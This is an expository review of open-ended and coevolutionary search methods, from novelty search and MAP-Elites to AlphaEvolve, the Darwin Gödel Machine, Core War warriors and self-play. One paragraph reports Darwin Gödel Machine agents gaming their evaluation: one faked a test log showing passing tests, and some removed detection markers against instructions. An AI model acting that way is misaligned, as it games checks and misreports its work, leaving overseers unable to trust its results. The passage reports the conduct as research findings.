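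where $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest. In the maze, the distance between two robots depends only on where they finish. With $k = 3$, a robot at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours scores 2. A robot at distances of 10, 12 and 14 scores 12, even if it finishes further from the exit. Once many robots have finished in the same corner, finishing there earns almost nothing, and the robots that do best are those that can steer past the next wall.

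In the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selection for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and random selection in 4. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that in an even more deceptive maze, selection for closeness failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. A related method, which rewards robots for departing from predicted behaviour, succeeded in 67.

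These results depend partly on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from their hard maze, robots could always find new places to finish by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, though selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in only 2.

Novelty search resembles negative frequency-dependent selection because both favour rare types, but in novelty search the advantage comes from a formula instead of parasites. The designer decides which differences in behaviour the formula measures. If it measures only where a robot ends up, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as identical.

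### MAP-Elites

Novelty search rewards a useless new behaviour as much as a useful one. Quality diversity methods instead keep the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known method, MAP-Elites:

1. Choose a performance score and a few features, such as a robot's speed as the score and its height and weight as the features. Divide each feature into ranges, which gives a grid of cells.
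2. Generate some random solutions, test them and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its solution.
4. Measure the copy's score and features.
5. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the solution already there. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until time runs out.

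Suppose a grid contains four robots with these speeds:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 7 | empty |
| Tall | 2 | empty | 4 |

The algorithm happens to pick the short, light robot, which has a speed of 5. The mutated copy has longer legs, so it belongs in the tall, light cell. Its speed is 3 and the robot already in that cell has a speed of 2, so the copy replaces it. The other three robots, including the parent, stay where they are.

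A search for the fastest robot would have discarded this copy because it is slower than its parent. In the grid, the copy can have offspring, and one might be a tall robot of medium weight with a speed of 9. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than a separate search for each cell did, because a good solution for one cell often descends from a solution in another. They describe their own results as preliminary.

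The variety in the grid comes from the designer. Tall robots survive because someone made height a feature, and they do not compete with short robots or create opportunities for them. Variety is therefore much more dependable than in coevolution, but the grid never gains a new feature. Digital Red Queen combines the two approaches by using MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight each other.

### AlphaEvolve

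Language models trained on large amounts of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work than random mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines such a model with an archive of programs.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its archive and prompts language models to improve them. The evaluator then runs and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive uses techniques such as MAP-Elites, with program length or code complexity as features, or "islands", which are partly separate populations.

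Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A faster method it found for one calculation cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the system slightly sped up its own development.

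The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 49, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubted that the new method was of much practical use, because it may multiply complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic answered this objection in June 2025 with a method that takes 48 multiplications without complex numbers. Davis also pointed out that Google DeepMind had not disclosed how much human effort and computing the results took, or which problems AlphaEvolve had failed to improve. Google DeepMind said that most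 experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) has since matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how researchers applied AlphaEvolve to a new area, where it found complicated structures that they use to prove that certain problems are hard to solve.

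None of these scores shows how much the archive contributes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar open-source systems. Each run had 100 rounds of changes. On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically had only six ancestors, so most of the other programs were on branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some of this repetition may be harmless, as when a model tries a new setting and then restores the old one.

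Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later progress in these runs could therefore have come from tuning one program, without an archive. The early rounds may still need an archive, since the tuning started from programs that evolution had already produced.

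### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that modify their own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on programming tasks instead.

Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, which includes its tools and instructions. In every round, the system picks a parent from the archive, another model suggests an improvement based on the parent's failures, and the parent makes the change to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The probability of picking an agent is proportional to

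$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains tasks in several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14.0% of a set of 50 Polyglot tasks. The table shows the best agents from the full system and from three altered versions:

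| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it had to continue from its latest agent even when that agent was bad. The version that always picks the best agent is a fairer test of whether weaker agents serve as stepping stones, and its lower score suggests that they do. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. The evidence is thin, because the gap on Polyglot is only four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with little variation, but Zhang and colleagues give only one score for each altered version.

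Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the SWE-bench run, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the evolved agent with almost no advantage, at 36.8% compared with 35.6% for the starting agent.

Better language models have since exceeded these scores. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, without evolving the code around it. Researchers have also changed the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole lineages are. The original system could not change its own archive or selection rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure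 for modifying agents editable.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one of the system's agents faked its test results. Instead of running tests on its code, the agent wrote a log that made it look as if the tests had run and passed. It later read this log and concluded that its changes were correct. The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem and gave it a score that used special markers to detect faked tool use. Many of the resulting agents improved, but some removed the markers despite instructions not to, and one of these got a perfect score without fixing the problem. The archive's record of every change helped the researchers notice the cheating but could not prevent it, because selection favours whatever raises the score.

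### CORAL

In most of these systems, fixed rules determine which stored programs the language model sees. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves this choice to the agents. Each agent works for a long time in its own workspace and can read a shared collection of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. The software occasionally prompts agents to write down what they have learned, or to try another approach if they have stopped making progress.

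In April 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that a single CORAL agent matched or beat three systems with fixed rules on all 11 mathematical and computing tasks when all four used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6. They count eight results as new records, but at the precision they give, only six beat the previous best, one of them by 2.6360 to 2.6359.

The clearest gain came on an Anthropic task to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. One agent reached 1,350, and four agents with a shared archive reached 1,103. Without notes and tools, a single agent reached only 1,601. Four agents that shared an archive also beat the best of four that worked separately on all three tasks where the team compared them. Attempts that built on another agent's program set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. Anthropic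 has since released stronger models, so the method could probably do better now.

What Qu and colleagues call co-evolution is closer to cooperation. The agents help each other towards a fixed goal, and one agent's progress does not change what the evaluator rewards in another. The experiments also cannot show whether agents choose past attempts better than fixed rules do, because the agents differ from the fixed-rule systems in other ways, such as being able to test their programs before submitting them.

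### Picbreeder and the structure of networks

Open-ended search might also affect how a solution works internally. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using networks from Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures. A Picbreeder network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. For three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), they used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same picture, then compared the two networks.

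The networks are small enough to inspect completely. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley call this a fractured entangled representation. Pieces of one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, are scattered across the network (fractured), and features that should be independent affect each other (entangled). They suggest that large models may have the same problem and may generalise and learn less well because of it.

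The comparison shows that two networks can produce the same picture in very different ways, so a good score is weak evidence about internal structure. It doesn't show that open-ended search caused the difference. The evolved networks began small and grew, visitors chose among their mutants, and nobody fixed the final picture in advance, and any of these could have contributed. Visitors may have favoured networks whose mutants looked sensible, much as parasites selected for hosts that could easily switch functions.

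An earlier experiment tested one of these factors, the use of an objective, without gradient descent. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley set existing Picbreeder images as targets and failed to reproduce them with the same evolutionary algorithm. This supports the idea that the target itself can be harmful.

Whether any of this applies to large language models is still conjecture. A network trained on one picture of a skull gets no examples of the mouth opening, so nothing in its training pushes it to represent the mouth separately. A language model is trained on an enormous variety of examples, which might push it towards cleaner structure.

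### Features chosen in advance

One objection to archives is that a designer must know beforehand which differences matter. The grid of robots sorts them only by height and weight, so a robot that has just learned to jump will disappear if it is slower than a walking robot of the same size, even though jumping might have been the more useful stepping stone.

Archives can work even with a crude measure of how solutions differ. Lehman and Stanley divided their hard maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze, though it took about three times as many trials. Recording 200 points along each robot's path, instead of only the last one, made no significant difference. Position is an obvious thing to measure in a maze, but nobody knows what to measure for a program that proves theorems. The length of its code is probably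 a poor guide to how original its ideas are.

Designers can have people or a foundation model judge what is interesting instead of choosing features themselves. Picbreeder relied on people, and other systems ask a model, so the search reflects the judge's tastes. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses no features and keeps every agent that can still edit code. This works for 80 agents, but a much longer run would need a way to decide which agents to focus on.

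A fixed score can limit the search even without chosen features. The Darwin Gödel Machine can branch from weak agents, but it still favours agents that solve more of the same programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve with the agents. A later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes the evaluators as well.

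## Competitive coevolution as a search method

Competitive coevolution replaces a fixed score with contests between candidates. A candidate's fitness is its average result against opponents that are evolving too:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} G(x,y),$$

where $Y$ is the current set of opponents and $G(x,y)$ is the result of candidate $x$ against opponent $y$. This is relative fitness. A program could score 0.9 in one generation and 0.4 in a later one without any change to its code, because its opponents have improved. Designers have to write the rules of the contest, but they don't have to rank tasks by difficulty or know what good play looks like. The drawback is that they can no longer tell from the score whether the programs are getting better.

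### Hillis's sorting networks

The best-known early success is an experiment that Hillis (1990) reported in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step, called an exchange, compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again.

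Shorter sorting networks make faster programs and circuits, so people had long tried to find the shortest one for 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 exchanges and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others reduced this to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and finally 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote. Testing a 16-number network on all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sequences of 0s and 1s shows whether it always works, because a network that sorts all of them will sort any numbers.

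Hillis placed 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 exchanges. The first 32 exchanges in each network came from the best networks people had designed, and the rest were random. In every generation, the software scored each network on a random sample of tests, removed the worse half and bred the survivors with their neighbours. Populations tended to get stuck on local fitness peaks after a few hundred generations, and the best network from these runs had 65 exchanges.

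The tests were also too easy. Without its last step, the three-number network still sorts seven of the eight possible sequences of 0s and 1s and fails only on 1, 1, 0. A random test therefore has a one in eight chance of exposing the flaw. With 16 numbers, the chance can be as low as one in 65,536. After the first few generations, almost all of Hillis's networks passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished between them.

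Hillis therefore added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 tests. It shared a place on the grid with a network and scored a point for every test that the network failed. When many networks had the same flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and the flawed networks became less common. This negative frequency-dependent selection kept any one imperfect design from taking over. Each network also needed only a few tests per generation, which saved computing time.

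With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges, four fewer than without them and one more than the record. The populations did not tend to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. Hillis called the results preliminary and gave only the best network from each kind of run, so the size of the typical improvement is unclear. The runs with parasites could also continue longer, but extra time would probably not have helped the other runs much, since they usually stopped improving early.

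Karl Sims used competition in 1994 to evolve virtual creatures. Both their bodies, which were made of simulated blocks, and the networks that controlled them evolved. Two creatures at a time fought over a cube, and the one closer to it at the end won. Miconi and Channon repeated the contest with a similar system in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. One of their creatures pinched the cube between its limbs and pulled it in, and another pushed its opponent away. Sims's scoring formula always gave the two competitors an average of 1, however good they were. He had no simple measure of overall success and judged the results by eye.

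### Cycling and forgetting

Hillis's problem had a final solution, because a network that sorts every input correctly beats every parasite. Many contests, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no strategy that beats every opponent. Suppose each generation trains only against the latest champion. If the champion plays rock, the next generation learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and then rock returns. In this pattern, called cycling, each new champion beats the one before it, but the players never get better.

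Training against all past champions stops the chase. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If rock, paper and scissors have appeared equally often, every reply beats one of them, draws with one and loses to one, so its average is

$$\frac{1 + 0 - 1}{3} = 0.$$

If rock, paper and scissors have appeared equally often in the history, every reply has the same average score and selection cannot favour any of them. If rock has appeared twice and the others once each, paper averages $+\tfrac14$, rock 0 and scissors $-\tfrac14$. Selection then favours paper, which evens out the history. But no history can make one of the three moves safe, and a player who wants to avoid being exploited has to mix them at random. A history is more useful when some strategies are better overall. For example, a fourth move that beat rock and scissors but lost to paper would average $\tfrac13$ against the equal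 history, so selection would favour it.

Real populations also cycle because they lose abilities they are not using. Suppose prey have evolved to dodge attacks from the left and from the right, and then for many generations every predator attacks from the left. Mutations that damage the unused dodge do no harm during this time, so they accumulate. Eventually a predator that attacks from the right does well again, although it would have failed against the prey's ancestors. Zaman and colleagues' digital parasites were less prone to cycling because they kept functions that had let them infect earlier hosts.

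In the 1990s, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved neural networks to control predator and prey robots. A predator scored 1 if it caught the prey and 0 if it did not, and the prey's scores were the reverse. The populations cycled between strategies. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) reports that Nolfi and Floreano concluded from this that competition does not guarantee continued improvement.

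### Disengagement

Coevolution can also stop because one side becomes too strong, a problem called disengagement. If every predator catches every prey, all the prey score 0 and all the predators score 1. A prey animal that almost escaped is no more likely to reproduce than one that never moved, and the best predator has no advantage over the worst. Both populations then change only at random. Reinforcement learning stalls for the same reason when every attempt earns the same reward.

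Designers sometimes handicap one side so that neither wins all the time. In one recent experiment with simulated robots, the prey's wheels could turn at 10 radians per second and the predators' at 8.5. The designers had to find this balance themselves, and it may not last as the robots evolve.

Another remedy, proposed in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), is to reward artificial parasites for being less virulent, like natural parasites that do not destroy their hosts. A parasite that defeats nearly every host earns less than one that defeats a moderate share, so selection keeps parasites that some hosts can beat. This helped in a simple model, and results with sorting networks suggested it could also help with practical problems. The method deliberately slows the stronger side, which makes sense if the designer only wants good hosts but less sense if both sides matter.

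### How to tell progress from change

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell whether a population is improving, cycling or drifting. The researcher saves the best individual from each generation and, after the run, tests it against the best opponents from all earlier generations.

Suppose the predators of generation 300 catch 50% of the current prey and 70% of the prey from generation 200. If they also catch 85% of the prey from generation 100, they have probably been improving throughout. But if they catch only 20% of the prey from generation 100, they have lost an ability, and prey that went back to that generation's strategy would mostly escape.

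Nolfi and Floreano extended this to a "master tournament", which also tests champions against opponents from later generations. With 500 generations, a full tournament takes 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon cut this to 2,500 by using only every tenth generation. In one of their runs, one population had apparently settled on a single type of creature by about generation 120, and later evolution only made small adjustments to it.

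Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed a test that takes less computation, the dominance tournament, which *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) applies to duelling robots. The first generation's champion is the first dominant strategy. A later champion becomes dominant only if it beats every previous dominant strategy, with 288 games for each comparison. A population that only alternates between old strategies will not produce new dominant ones. But a dominant strategy may lose to an earlier champion that was never dominant, so the test can miss some forgetting.

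All of these tests compare individuals from the same run. A population could get better and better at beating its own ancestors while remaining helpless against a strategy that never evolved there. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore separates three kinds of progress:

- local progress, against current or recent opponents
- historical progress, against opponents from earlier generations
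- global progress, against all possible opponents.

Nobody can test a robot against all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress by testing it against opponents from separate runs. Testing it against later generations of opponents from the same run also gives some indication of global progress.

### Halls of fame and shared rewards

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew added old opponents to training. Their "hall of fame" stores the best individual from every generation, and new candidates compete against a sample of these as well as current opponents. A candidate that can no longer beat an old strategy scores lower.

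Rosin and Belew also used fitness sharing, in which all the candidates that beat an opponent split the reward for it:

$$f(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{beaten by}\ x} \frac{1}{n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of candidates that beat opponent $y$. Suppose nine candidates each beat opponents A and B, while a tenth beats only C. Each of the nine scores $\tfrac19 + \tfrac19 \approx 0.22$ and the tenth scores 1. Without sharing, the tenth would have the lowest score and would probably disappear, and the population would lose its only answer to C.

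A hall of fame does not guarantee global progress. Nolfi and Floreano found that it made newer robots much better at beating old opponents. But Miconi and Channon report that, in some circumstances, these robots lost to robots that had evolved without a hall of fame. The 2015 review suggests that this happens because candidates adapt more and more to their opponents' ancestors and less to the current generation. If the software draws opponents evenly from a hall of fame with 1,000 members, the newest one appears in only one contest in a thousand.

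### Methods that kept improving

Later experiments show that some methods can maintain progress over many generations. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) compared plain coevolution of predators and prey with two versions that filter out changes useful only against current opponents, using five runs of each method. Plain coevolution showed no evidence of historical or global progress. In tests against opponents from generation 150,000, predators evolved with the standard filter improved up to generation 80,000 and prey up to generation 120,000. With a simplified filter, predators improved up to generation 90,000 and prey up to generation 110,000.

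*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares four methods that all have some protection against cycling. The robots were again predators and prey, simulated in a walled arena three metres square. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps.

The Archive method draws opponents at random from a hall of fame. Maxsolve\* limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and discards those that others consistently match or outperform. Archive\* evolves ten populations on each side, which all add to a shared archive and make its opponents more varied.

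The Generalist method has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations, it copies ten predators at random and trains the copies against the ten prey that do best against them. It then tests the copies against all 80 prey. A copy joins the population only if it outperforms one of the weakest predators, so a change that helps against the ten training opponents but makes the robot worse against the others tends to disappear. The prey evolve in the same way.

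To compare the results, the researchers took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and tested every predator against every prey. A predator scores close to 1 if it catches the prey almost at once and 0 if it never does. The prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
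| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist robots improved in every phase. The others sometimes got worse before they improved again. Archive\* did significantly better than the plain Archive, which suggests that the variety of old opponents matters as well as their number.

Even the Generalist robots had weaknesses. One predator was good against most prey, but it only spun on the spot when one prey moved back and forth. The comparison also covers only one task, and the opponents in the final test all came from the same four methods. A very different kind of prey might change the ranking.

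### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mutate programs and made every new program fight the earlier champions. The fights took place in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, and the game loads them into a circular memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each in turn. The last warrior still running wins.

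Unlike the programs in Tierra, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' code. Some warriors scatter "bombs" through the memory. A bomb is an instruction that stops any process that runs it. Other warriors fill the memory with copies of themselves or search for an opponent before they attack.

The system starts with one warrior and evolves a second to beat it. In each later round, it evolves a new warrior to beat all the previous champions, with all of them in the same memory. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. MAP-Elites keeps the best warrior for each combination of two features, the amount of memory it uses and the number of parallel processes it starts. The fitness of warrior $i$ in a battle of $N$ warriors over $T$ time steps is

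$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau},$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if not. At each step, the survivors share the same total reward. If two warriors fight and one stops halfway through, the survivor gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, a total of 1.5, while the loser gets 0.5. Warriors therefore gain by surviving and by eliminating others early.

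Kumar and colleagues first tried evolution against fixed opponents, running a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by human programmers. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most were specialists that had learned to defeat their own training opponent.

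The team then ran the full system 96 times, each time from a different human warrior. They measured generality as the share of 317 human warriors that an evolved warrior beat or tied one on one. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the best warriors reached 84.5%. Generality rose even when new warriors trained against only the latest champion, but each round's search began with all the previous champions in its archive, so these runs could still retain old strategies.

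A longer history of opponents reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted the sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer of these cycles when new warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest.

It is less clear how much of the rise in generality came from opponents that adapt. Later champions had more rounds of search behind them and, in most runs, trained against several opponents at once. Kumar and colleagues did not compare them with warriors trained for just as long against a fixed group of human warriors. The old champions also never changed. Because only the newest warrior adapted in each round, the system is closer to a hall of fame than to the mutual adaptation of hosts and parasites.

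Each round's search worked better when it kept a variety of warriors. The team replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, which kept only the best warrior so far and discarded weaker ones that could have led to better ones. New warriors then performed significantly worse against the earlier champions, especially in later rounds.

Warriors from different runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on, even though every run had started from a different warrior. Kumar and colleagues compared behaviour by listing each warrior's fitness against every human warrior in the test set, and these lists became more similar across the 96 runs. The differences in source code between runs, which the team measured using embeddings, stayed about the same. Embeddings are a crude way to compare programs, but these captured something relevant, since a simple model could use them to predict 46% of the variation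 in generality.

Competition therefore made these warriors both more capable and more similar in what they could do. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, such as the eyes of insects and mammals. The warriors may have converged because some Core War strategies work against almost any opponent. Warriors with many parallel processes tended to do best, probably because an opponent has to stop every process to win. However, the convergence was weak and did not appear in every run. If the trend continued, the warriors would need an exponentially growing number of rounds to converge completely.

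## Self-play and populations of opponents

Self-play, in which a learner plays against itself, is older than most of the methods above. Arthur Samuel used it for checkers in 1959, and *SPADE* (2026) traces the modern history of self-play to TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro trained to play backgammon in the 1990s. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for any training in which at least one agent improves by playing against a changing set of opponents.

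A learner and its copy are equally strong, so each wins about half the games, the success rate that gives reinforcement learning the most training signal. *TerraZero* (2026), which applies self-play to simulated driving, calls this an automatic curriculum because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so nobody has to design harder situations.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

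An evenly matched opponent keeps challenging the learner, but does not guarantee that it makes useful progress. That guarantee comes from a property of two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this. In a game that treats both players the same, the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is the best average result any opponent can get against it:

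$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\pi} G(\pi, \sigma).$$

If a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win every game by playing paper. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20% has an exploitability of 0.2, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 20%. A player who chooses each with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

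Drabent points out in *Beyond Zero-Sum* that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value and that their strategies are interchangeable. A learner that finds any one of them will therefore not lose on average, whoever it plays. It doesn't need to know anything about its future opponents, so training against itself is enough.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, proves that ReBeL, which combines self-play with search, converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, including games such as poker where players hide information from each other. Plain self-play has no such guarantee, because it can cycle through the same strategies.

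### Policy-space response oracles

One remedy is to keep the old opponents and work out how much weight each deserves. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play all the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
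3. Use the table to choose a mixture of the existing policies, for example a Nash equilibrium of the small game it describes.
4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the set and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, the algorithm needs only three rounds:

| Round | Policies so far | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average result |
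|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing beats the mixture | 0 |

The last column is also the exploitability of the mixture. A learner that trained only against the newest policy would return to rock in the third round.

The choice of mixture affects what each new policy learns. If step 3 gave every policy equal weight, a method known as fictitious play, the opponents in the second round would be half rock and half paper. Scissors would average 0 against them and paper 0.5, so the algorithm would add paper a second time before adding scissors. An equilibrium mixture, however, may give some policies no weight, in which case the new policy never learns how to play against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy a small share of the games.

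In a real game, step 4 means training a neural network for a long time, and the result is only roughly the best response. The game may also have too many strategies to go through. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the algorithm has to list every one, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In a comparison of more than 7,000 training runs on games with hidden information, more elaborate methods built on fictitious play and on equilibrium mixtures did not outperform generic reinforcement learning in self-play.

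### The spinning top

The number of old opponents a learner needs depends on how many ways there are to play at a given level of skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but an enormous number of ways to be mediocre.

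"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a very large number of strategies of middling skill that beat one another in cycles. Suppose each player can signal $n$ bits to the other before the result is settled. The players can then use their opening moves to announce identity numbers, look up the two numbers in a shared table of results, and play on so that the listed winner wins. The table can be filled in any way, so for any pattern of wins and losses the game contains $2^n$ strategies that follow it. One such pattern is a single cycle, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Sensible players wouldn't use any of them, but a learning algorithm that starts from random moves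 might.

The number of opponents in training should match the number of strategies at the learner's current level that beat each other in cycles. Suppose three kinds of beginner beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, and an expert beats all three. A learner that faces one beginner at a time can cycle forever, but if it has to beat all three at once, only the expert's strategy works. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this for games made up of such layers. The population must be at least as large as the largest layer the learner still has to pass through, so a learner that starts above the largest layer, thanks to search or to imitating people, can train against fewer opponents.

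They tested the idea on nine games, collecting about 1,000 players for each, mostly search programs of different strengths. Small populations cycled in every game, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. Some games invented for theorists behave differently. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the variety of strategies keeps growing with skill. The evidence for the shape is good for small games such as Go on a 3×3 board, but nobody can sample the strategies of full-sized Go evenly enough to check it there.

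### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, a search uses the network to look ahead along the most promising lines, and usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred and its prediction towards the actual result, so the next search starts from a better network.

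AlphaZero trained only against its own latest version, without a league of rivals or stored champions. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. This fits the spinning-top picture, in which search makes the learner strong enough for a single opponent to suffice.

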